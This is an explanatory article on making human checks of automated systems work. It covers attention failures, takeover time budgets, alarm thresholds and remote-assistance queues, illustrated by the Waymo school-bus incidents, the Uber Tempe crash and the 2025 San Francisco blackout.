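# How alerts, confirmation prompts and displays decide whether a human check on an automated system works

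## What a human check has to do, and how it fails

A human check is a point at which a person must notice, approve, correct or stop what an automated system does. Engineers also call it human-in-the-loop validation, and regulators usually call it human oversight. The system does most of the work, and the person handles the cases it gets wrong. Examples include a nurse answering a heart monitor's alarm, a pilot taking over from the autopilot, and a programmer approving a command before an AI agent runs it.

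Lawmakers and companies rely heavily on these checks because technical safeguards always leave some risk. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts such oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The paper also warns of an "illusion of human control", in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to prevent it.

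### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms, hinged signs that order traffic to halt, extended from the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers who meet a bus showing these signals to stop and stay stopped. The fullest account of what followed is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary summary by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

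An empty robotaxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then went past the bus in the lane beside it. While stopped, the robotaxi sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless vehicles over a network on request: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi drove on past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

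The robotaxi was already doing what the law required when the question went out, and the wrong answer led it to leave a safe position. A human check can therefore add an error, which is worse than failing to catch one. Gaube and colleagues account for this in their most demanding standard of oversight, which they call synergy. It requires the person to step in when the machine is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, so that oversight also limits the risks of human intervention.

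### The five steps

A human check works only if the person notices what needs attention, understands what is going on, decides what to do, acts on the decision, and does all this before the harm occurs. Failing any one of these five requirements defeats the check. If each is met 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones were met, the whole check succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power).

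The NTSB summary does not explain the agent's wrong answer in Austin, so it is unknown which step failed. The summary does not give the response time or describe what the agent saw on the screen. Darkness and rain are unlikely causes because it was daylight and the weather was clear, but the account leaves at least the following possibilities open.

| Step | What the agent had to do | What may have gone wrong |
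|---|---|---|
| Notice | See the lights and the stop arms in the images from the car | The view was too small or badly angled, or a still image caught the strobing lights between flashes |
| Understand | Connect the question with the scene | The agent took "active signals" to mean something else, looked at the wrong vehicle, or read the passing cars as a sign that the bus had finished loading |
| Decide | Choose an answer that keeps the car still in case of doubt | The agent was unsure and guessed |
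| Act | Enter the intended answer | The agent meant "Yes" and selected "No" |
| In time | Answer calmly, from a current picture | The agent hurried, or the images lagged behind the street |

Each possibility calls for a different fix. Retraining the agent, for example, would not help if the image was delayed. "Human error" is therefore a poor diagnosis even when it is accurate, because it identifies where the check failed but not why. The headline of *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing*, in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet (2026), went further than the investigators, who have not yet determined a probable cause. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported for Reuters that the passing cars prompted the robotaxi's question. That may be true, but the agency's text gives only the order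 of events. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

According to Ride AI's *No, Waymos are not remote controlled*, a newsletter article on Waymo's own description of the service, the car's software can accept or reject an agent's advice. On 12 January the software stopped for the bus unaided, then drove on after a one-word answer from an agent in Michigan. The investigators have not said whether the software checked that answer against its own cameras, or what the car would have done if no answer had come.

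### The recall and the federal query

The January case came during a longer dispute. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off and past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can press for recalls, described the manoeuvre in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), when it opened its first evaluation in October. The Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to its lawyers' letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025).

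NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the recall it filed on 10 December 2025. The driving software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes compute that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

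That fault lay entirely in the software's reasoning. On East Oltorf Street, eight weeks after the correction, the car stopped and stayed put until a person told it there was nothing to stop for. Changing how the software ranks "do not block the bus" against "remain stationary" does not prevent a remote agent from giving a wrong answer. The illegal passes continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gave the district's total as 24 by the middle of January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reported another on 25 March. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo had refused.

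On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall fixed the problem it was meant to fix. It covers 2,895 vehicles, close to three quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed, but will examine whether it was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

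Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Waymo may have made real progress, but citations are a loose measure of it. A citation requires a camera or an officer to record the pass and an authority to pursue it, and schools are closed for much of the summer. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and there is no public figure for how many of the later ones involved a remote agent. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the remaining problem lies in the driving software and how much in the human check.

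Human drivers pass stopped school buses far more often than robotaxis do. Austin's school district recorded thousands of violations in the same school year, and School Bus Fleet reported that people were driving in the vast majority of them. This is relevant to whether robotaxis make streets safer overall, but has little to do with whether the check worked, because a check is meant to make the machine safer than it would be without one.

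### Approving, supervising and answering on request

Human checks come in two basic designs. In the first, the machine prepares each action and waits for a person to approve it. If the approver is absent or distracted, the action is delayed. The danger is that someone approves too easily. In the second, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises, watching and intervening if necessary. Inattention is dangerous in this design because the machine carries on unless somebody stops it. Gaube and colleagues divide supervision into monitoring, which is the continuing observation of what the system does, and intervening, which they say requires enough understanding to see that intervention is needed and enough control to carry it out.

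Waymo's remote assistance resembles approval, with the large difference that the software chooses when to involve a person. Agents advise but do not drive, and only a special response team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for roughly every 43 vehicles. One person could not supervise that many cars in traffic, and Waymo does not claim that its agents do.

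The arrangement uses people sparingly, but it can catch an error only when the software flags a situation as uncertain and sends a question to an agent. In the fault behind the 2025 recall, the software determined that the car should drive on, and Waymo's description of the fault mentions no question to an agent. If none was sent, a more careful agent with a better screen would have made no difference.

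People outside the companies don't know how often the software asks for help. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office sent seven autonomous vehicle operators 14 questions about their remote assistance. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* article noted that all seven declined to disclose how often their staff step in. Any outside estimate of the agents' workload or error rate would naturally start with that figure.

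### How attention and judgement go wrong

The best-known way that human checks on automation fail is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms. An error of commission occurs when a person follows a wrong instruction or recommendation from the machine, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose because a program suggested it. An error of omission occurs when a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous drug combination that the program didn't flag.

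Institutions can fall into the same habit. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were thieves than that the program was defective. People can also trust automation too little, and the same study discusses a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system in which distrust did the harm. People therefore need to know when a particular machine deserves trust, and telling them to trust machines less is not a general cure. Experiments on automation bias have tested several ways of helping people make that judgment.

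Complacency means that a person who trusts a system monitors it less often or less carefully. It is closely related to automation bias, which affects what people conclude rather than where they look, and one easily leads to the other. Kahn and colleagues give an example from 2016, when Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's constant attention. McNeill had good reason to know the system's limits, yet he reported growing so comfortable with it that he became absorbed in emails and calls while the car went past exits. NHTSA later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part, and concluded that the design did too little to keep drivers engaged.

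Alarm fatigue begins with too little trust in the signal. After exposure to many alarms that needed no action, people respond to new ones slowly or not at all. Some of those earlier alarms are false, meaning the reported condition is absent, as when a sensor slips off a patient's finger and the monitor signals a stopped pulse. Others are nuisance alarms, which are correct but call for no action, such as a warning about a brief dip in oxygen that corrects itself. The staff's reaction is partly sensible, because if only 5 alarms in 100 are true, a nurse who hears one has good reason to expect that it isn't. Habituation also contributes, since attention to any signal weakens when it is repeated without consequence, and this requires no reasoning. Studies of alarm fatigue in hospitals have measured both the large number of alarms and the slowing of responses.

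The standard definition of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995, is perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. In the Austin case, full situation awareness would have meant seeing the stop arms, understanding that children were boarding, and anticipating that the car would drive on after a "No". The last part is easy to overlook. An agent who thinks they are only labeling a picture may answer less cautiously than one who knows that the answer sets a car in motion.

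A mode error is an action that would be right in one state of a machine but is taken while the machine is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is a harmless example. A driver makes the same kind of mistake by taking both hands off the wheel, believing that automatic steering is on, when it has just switched itself off. The driver may see the road perfectly but not know the machine's state, which is hard to keep track of when the machine can change it by itself.

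### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that improving an automated system can make the human's part harder, even though a better system needs human intervention less often. She observed that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, yet they leave that same operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

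The argument against this division of labour starts with skills, which fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may perform like an inexperienced one, yet operators have to take over when something is wrong and the work calls for more skill than usual. They also lose their knowledge of the process, because people build it by controlling the process and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. Research on vigilance had also found that even motivated people cannot concentrate for much longer than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if the computer is there because it decides faster or better than a person, a person cannot check its decisions in real time.

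Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. This conflicts with the commercial case for automation, in which rare intervention is a reason to spend less on the people who intervene.

Bainbridge based the paper's argument on the psychology of its day, with industrial process control and aircraft in mind, and parts of it fit remote assistance poorly. For example, an agent who answers questions from cars all day gets plenty of practice at answering. But Bainbridge also observed that operators in process plants would come to the control room a quarter of an hour or more before their shift, to get a feel for what the process was doing before they had to control it. This observation is very relevant to remote agents, who have no such time to prepare. A question may be about a bus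 that stopped before the agent joined, on a street the agent was not watching, and the car is already waiting for a reply.

Training alone cannot make up for the weaknesses of a human check, so much depends on how designers build it. They meet its problems in a fairly fixed order. The first is time, because no display helps a person who has too few seconds to use it. The time budget runs from the first usable signal to the last moment at which a response still prevents harm, and the default action is what the machine does if no answer arrives by then. Designers next set the alarm threshold, which determines how many of the alarms are true and so whether people believe them, and word the alerts and questions. They then design the display of the machine's state, the confirmation prompt, which holds an action until a person approves it, and the review of the machine's recommendations. Once the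 check exists, somebody has to test it by measuring the share of dangerous errors it stops. The last problems are the legal duties and who is responsible when a check fails.

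## Working out whether a person can answer in time

To draw up a time budget, the designer starts with the time between the first usable signal and the last useful response. The designer then subtracts the time the signal takes to reach the person, the time the person needs to notice, understand, decide and act, and the time the machine takes to respond. The remainder is the margin. If it is negative, the check cannot work however good the person is, and the designer has to get an earlier signal, shorten a step or give the job to the machine.

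Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h while its driver reads, and its sensors detect a blocked lane 250 metres ahead. At that speed, the car would reach the obstruction in 9 seconds. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, stops it in 55 metres, so braking has to begin while the car is still 2 seconds away, which is 7 seconds after the detection. The durations in the table are assumed for this example.

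| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Signal reaches the driver | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| Driver notices it | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Driver understands the situation | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Driver decides to brake | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Driver's foot reaches and presses the pedal | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Brakes build up pressure | 0.3 | 2.0 |

A driver who needs 4.5 seconds to understand the situation, instead of 2, overruns this budget by half a second. Even that small overrun means the car would hit the obstruction at about 50 km/h, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. It is also easy to count the time to the collision (9 seconds) instead of the time to the last useful response (7 seconds), which makes the margin look twice as large as it is.

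In practice the steps overlap. A driver's hands can move before the driver has understood anything, so a sensor that detects hands on the wheel doesn't show that the driver is ready to take control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, cite evidence that drivers get physically ready to steer in about the same time whatever the situation, perhaps by reflex. They therefore count a takeover as complete only at the first deliberate steering or braking. For the same reason, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes between when drivers press the mode-switch button, when their eyes return to the road, and when they consciously take control.

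### How long drivers take

Most of the measurements come from drivers resuming control of automated cars. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies containing 520 mean or median takeover times. Almost all the studies used driving simulators. Takeover time ran from a takeover request or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Liang and colleagues report that these means and medians averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

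Much of that range comes from differences between the tasks. In one experiment, participants braked for a conspicuous red stop sign in 0.87 seconds on average. In another, participants saw a 60-second countdown and took over after an average of 19.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Those drivers could have responded sooner, but the countdown gave them a minute. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss found the same pattern at shorter intervals. Drivers with 3 seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds available took 3.04. A response time measured under one time limit is therefore poor evidence of how quickly people will respond under another.

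Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. They were quicker when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. The practice effect is a reason for caution about all these numbers, because a volunteer may face several takeovers in an hour, while an ordinary driver may go months without one.

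Measurements from real roads also have problems. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, but test drivers know that they are there to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Many drivers in such cars take over without any request, so there is no obvious point from which to time their response. The study instead measures the time between the driver's first action and the system disengaging. This is useful, but it doesn't show how quickly the driver responded to the hazard that prompted the action.

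### Why the slowest drivers matter most

An average takeover time is a bad basis for a time budget because response times are skewed. Nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, but some people take a very long time, which pulls the mean above the median. In the 14 studies for which Zhang and colleagues had both figures, the mean was about 12% higher. The gap can be much larger in a small group. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), the nine drivers who were alerted by sound alone had a median of 2.76 seconds and a mean of 3.78. Nine people are too few to establish how common slow responses are.

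For a rough calculation, assume that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, with the mean of 2.72 seconds and the 12% gap between mean and median. A time budget equal to the mean would then be too short for about 40% of drivers. Five seconds would be too short for 1 driver in 15, seven seconds for 1 in 70, and ten seconds for 1 in 600. The real figures depend on the road and on what the driver was doing, but a budget long enough for nearly all drivers has to be several times the average takeover time.

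Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and the standard deviation rise together, so whatever slows the average driver tends to slow the slowest drivers by more. In the same rough model, adding one second to the mean raises the time needed to cover 99% of drivers from 7.4 to 10.2 seconds. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on that study, pointed out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, so an average hides the drivers who crash.

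Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the time budget grows beyond what a driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. They cite a warning from another study that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose a budget that adapts to the situation, consisting of a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. This is sensible, but the car would have to predict how slow a particular driver will be, and a wrong prediction would do most harm to the slow drivers the buffer is meant to protect.

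### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A test car run by Uber was driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road, and Uber's design relied on that person to intervene in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its final report, published in 2019.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
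|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Laser sensors detect her too; the software's classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but does not predict that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her |
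| 1.2 | She is fully in the car's path, and steering around her is no longer possible; a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, the car begins to slow, and an alert sounds for the operator |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

According to the NTSB, the operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the collision. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The agency named the phone distraction as the probable cause, and also faulted Uber's safety management and its supervision of operators. Investigators judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

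At 44 mph, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 28 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds at its original speed. The last moment at which braking could have stopped the car in time was therefore 1.4 seconds before impact. Radar had detected Herzberg 4.2 seconds before that moment, which would have given an operator who was watching the road a short but usable time to respond. The alert came 1.2 seconds after it, too late to work as a takeover request, so the human check depended entirely on someone watching an almost uneventful road without a break. Vigilance research had shown decades earlier that people do this badly.

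Uber had added the one-second suppression to keep false detections from causing hard braking. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one. Each decision may have had a reason, but together they left one person responsible for handling emergencies when the system's alert would come too late for them to respond.

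### Rules that allow for slow people

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car within its lane while the driver attends to something else. To hand control back to the driver, the system issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to bring itself to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. The system has to keep driving during those ten seconds, and has to react to an imminent collision by itself.

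Ten seconds is roughly what one of the reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues considered adequate. The regulation's provision for what happens afterwards is more important. If a driver needs twelve seconds, the car is already slowing down with its hazard lights on, a fallback the operator in Tempe did not have. Slowing down this way is unpleasant and sometimes risky, but much better than having nobody in control.

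The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets the minimum times, in minutes, that nuclear plant designers must allow for operators to diagnose an event and respond. If an accident would leave less time, the designers can't rely on the operators and have to automate the response. NUREG-1852, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2007, covers actions that operators take by hand after a fire. A plant must show that the action is feasible, which includes having enough time to detect the fire, work out what to do and walk to the equipment. It must also show that the action is reliable, with extra time for whatever a rehearsal leaves out, such as smoke or a less experienced crew.

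The demonstration is valuable because designers tend to underestimate response times, as Boeing did with 737 MAX pilots. Unlike a simulator study of drivers, a rehearsal uses the right people and equipment, but it produces only a few measurements, and the participants know what is coming. Adding a margin is a reasonable way to deal with both problems.

### What a tenfold credit is worth

Chemical plants and refineries usually use layer of protection analysis to quantify how much an operator's response reduces risk. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous event would occur without protection, then divide by a factor for each independent safeguard. An operator's response to an alarm normally counts for a factor of ten at most, which assumes that it fails at least one time in ten. The response counts only if the alarm is clear, the operator knows what to do and there is enough time to do it.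 Many companies require at least ten minutes.

For example, a tank might overflow dangerously once in ten years if nobody intervened, a rate of 0.1 a year. Full credit for an alarm cuts that rate tenfold, to 0.01 a year, or once in a hundred years. If the company's limit is once in 10,000 years, other safeguards, such as an automatic shut-off valve and a basin that contains the spill, must reduce the rate by a further factor of 100. If operators miss three alarms in ten, the tank overflows once in 33 years with the alarm alone. If they have too little time to respond, the alarm earns no credit and the rate is once in ten years again. A site with 50 such tanks relying on alarms alone should expect an overflow every two years even when every operator performs as assumed.

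The safeguards also have to be independent. If a stuck level gauge causes an overflow and the alarm relies on the same gauge, the alarm won't sound, so the operator's response can't be counted as a safeguard.

A failure rate of one in ten is tolerable in this setting because operators rarely have to respond. But if remote agents failed at the same rate and answered 1,000 safety-critical questions a day, they would get 100 of them wrong. Waymo's agents may well do much better, since answering is their daily job, but the number of requests, which the companies refuse to disclose, still matters as much as the quality of each answer.

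### The San Francisco blackout

In the cases so far, one person was assigned to each machine. With remote assistance, a small group of agents helps thousands of cars, which works as long as the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused many cars to need help at once.

A substation fire caused the outage. According to the utility's timeline, reported by Smart Cities Dive, a significant outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published days later, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, though, a car first sends a confirmation request to remote assistance,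 a precaution Waymo introduced when its service was new.

Waymo (2026) gave the details in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo began returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. A car that has sent such a request waits until an agent deals with it, which usually happens promptly. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stayed at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up parking or recalling its cars.

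*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. Dispatchers sent out an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Staff called the company's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. During a building fire reported at 5:32, another Waymo car completely blocked Grant Avenue and held up a fire unit. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Immobilised cars also blocked public transport in seven reported incidents, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

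Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually telephoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be off the road immediately. Two queues had failed at once, with cars waiting for agents and the people trying to report the stuck cars waiting for Waymo. The hotline had also had trouble in June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, five calls in one evening brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

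The backlog does not explain every incident. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was in the way, more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. Most incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending rides does not clear a car from an intersection, and a Waymo manager said at a hearing the following March that the company had let trips in progress continue so that riders would reach their destinations.

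Measuring the harm is difficult because the blackout was itself an emergency. The city's 911 operators received about 40% more calls than usual, most of them unrelated to robotaxis. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers the 42 an undercount because staff had more urgent work than filing reports, and it does not claim to know how much of the disruption the cars caused.

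### Was it 1,500 cars?

Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages between noon and 11 p.m., while 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. That is an average of almost two stoppages per vehicle, so some cars must have stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco noted. Some accounts, including the summary of the March hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrongly state that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled.

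The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says its total may also include cars held up by ordinary congestion or other drivers. More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the vehicle in 63 cases. "Over 1,500 stranded robotaxis" is wrong, but the correct figures are not very reassuring, because a three-minute stop can hold up a fire engine and Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted.

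### How a queue runs away

Suppose 70 agents are working, the worldwide figure Waymo gave for February 2026, and each request takes 30 seconds, which is a guess. Together the agents clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, about what a quarter of the 829 cars would send if each sent one a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the end of the queue waits more than four minutes.

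The backlog takes longer to clear than the surge lasted. If arrivals then drop to 100 a minute, agents reduce the backlog by 40 a minute and need another 15 minutes to finish. Meanwhile, every car in the queue is stopped, perhaps in front of another robotaxi.

Managers get little warning of this. If requests arrived at random at an average of 133 a minute, 95% of capacity, standard queueing formulas predict an average wait of only about five seconds. A large team absorbs ordinary fluctuations, so waits can stay short until demand exceeds capacity. Staffing for a normal evening's average demand does not protect against an event that affects every car in a district.

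The queue in this example can't exceed 829 requests, because each of the 829 waiting cars has only one outstanding. At 30 seconds per request, 70 agents would clear that queue in about six minutes. Some cars blocked streets for much longer. Requests may have taken more than 30 seconds, or fewer agents may have been free, since the same group also serves other cities. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested another explanation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, before Waymo had published its own. He has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that cannot move until someone frees the car in front.

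If agents spent 20 seconds on each request instead of 30, the same 70 people could clear 210 a minute and the queue in the example would never form. But they would have ten fewer seconds to look at the scene and understand it, which is the reason for involving a person at all. Hiring enough agents for the worst day is expensive, and most of the extra agents would usually have nothing to do.

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It now receives an internal alert when questions about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there have the context they need. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars at dark lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This is probably the right fix for the traffic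 problem, but it removes the human check in the conditions that overloaded it. Its safety therefore depends on how often agents had been stopping cars from making mistakes at dark signals, a figure Waymo has not published.

### Network latency and the time to an answer

Public debate about remote assistance has focused on latency, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the agent. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found average one-way latencies from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Waymo gives a median of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, a difference the report criticises as a risk of using staff in the Philippines.

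That difference adds up to a fifth of a second over a round trip. It would matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, and the report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It matters little when an agent takes several seconds to read and answer a question, and not at all when the question waits four minutes in a queue. Long or irregular delays can still show an agent an outdated picture, so latency should have a limit, but no federal standard sets one for remote assistance.

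The senator had asked for the average and worst-case time from a vehicle's request until a person begins to deal with it, which is a more useful measure. Aurora (2026) and six other companies replied in February and March, but mostly left this unanswered. Waymo defined latency as transmission time only, and added that the average time from request to advice, including the agent's review, was "a matter of seconds". It also said that its cars resolve most of their requests on their own before an agent responds.

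Both statements may be true and still be of little use to a city. A fleet that sends many requests in a year can have them answered in a few seconds on average and still leave hundreds of cars waiting for minutes on one evening. For planning, the useful figures are the time within which agents answer 99% of requests and the same figure for the busiest hour of the year.

### What the machine does when nobody answers

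Every time budget runs out for somebody, so the designer has to choose a default action. There are four basic choices.

| Default action | Works well when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The machine is already in a safe place, or movement is the main hazard | It blocks an ambulance, stands in a fast lane or sits on a railway crossing |
| Continue | The machine can handle the situation and the person was only confirming | The question arose because the machine had misunderstood the scene |
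| Hand over | A capable person is present and has enough time | The person is distracted, asleep or absent |
| Retreat to a safe state | A safe place exists and the machine can reach it unaided | The route is blocked, or every machine heads for the same place |

In their letters to the senator, the companies mostly describe what their vehicles do without remote help. Aurora's driverless trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no specialist responded. Zoox's robotaxis can pull over without a connection. Motional's vehicles come to a controlled stop, and staff go out to them if nobody can resolve the situation remotely. Waymo says its cars can drive on and find a suitable place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance.

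Waymo attributes the trouble in San Francisco to a shortage of answers and does not mention the connection. If a car pulls over when its connection fails but waits indefinitely when the connection works and nobody replies, its default action doesn't cover late answers. A timer would fix this by making the car treat a late answer like a lost connection. At a dark traffic signal, the car could then proceed as at a four-way stop if its software was confident that the way was clear, or turn off the road and park.

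Smith argues that the classification of automated vehicles should depend on this behaviour. The engineering standard that defines levels of automation requires a Level 4 vehicle to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help, and Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. If a car just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably put it at Level 3, which relies on a person as a fallback. The classification matters because a company that counts any stop as safe has little reason to build anything better.

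Whether a car should wait by default depends on the situation. Waiting was the correct response to the school bus in Austin because moving was dangerous, but a car that waits at a dark intersection with a fire engine behind it creates a danger. A designer can choose between these defaults only if the software can distinguish the situations, which is hardest in the unusual conditions that lead a car to request help.

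Waymo's difficulties with stopped cars have continued since the blackout. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that the mayor had called for statewide standards after Waymo vehicles contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (18 November 2026) described another suspension, after cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams. Stopping before deep water protects the passengers, but turning back earlier is better, and to do that the car must recognise the problem while it can still leave.

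The best time to send a question is therefore before the car reaches the place where it would have to wait. At 30 km/h, a car that detects a dark signal from 100 metres away has 12 seconds before it arrives. If it sends the question then, an agent has time for an ordinary answer, and if none comes the car can still pull in at the kerb or take a side street.

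## Setting alarm thresholds so that alarms are believed

An earlier alert gives a person more time to respond, but it is based on weaker evidence that something is wrong, so more alerts turn out to be needless. The designer controls this trade-off with the alarm threshold, the level of evidence at which the machine raises an alarm. A low threshold helps only if people still respond to the alarms it produces.

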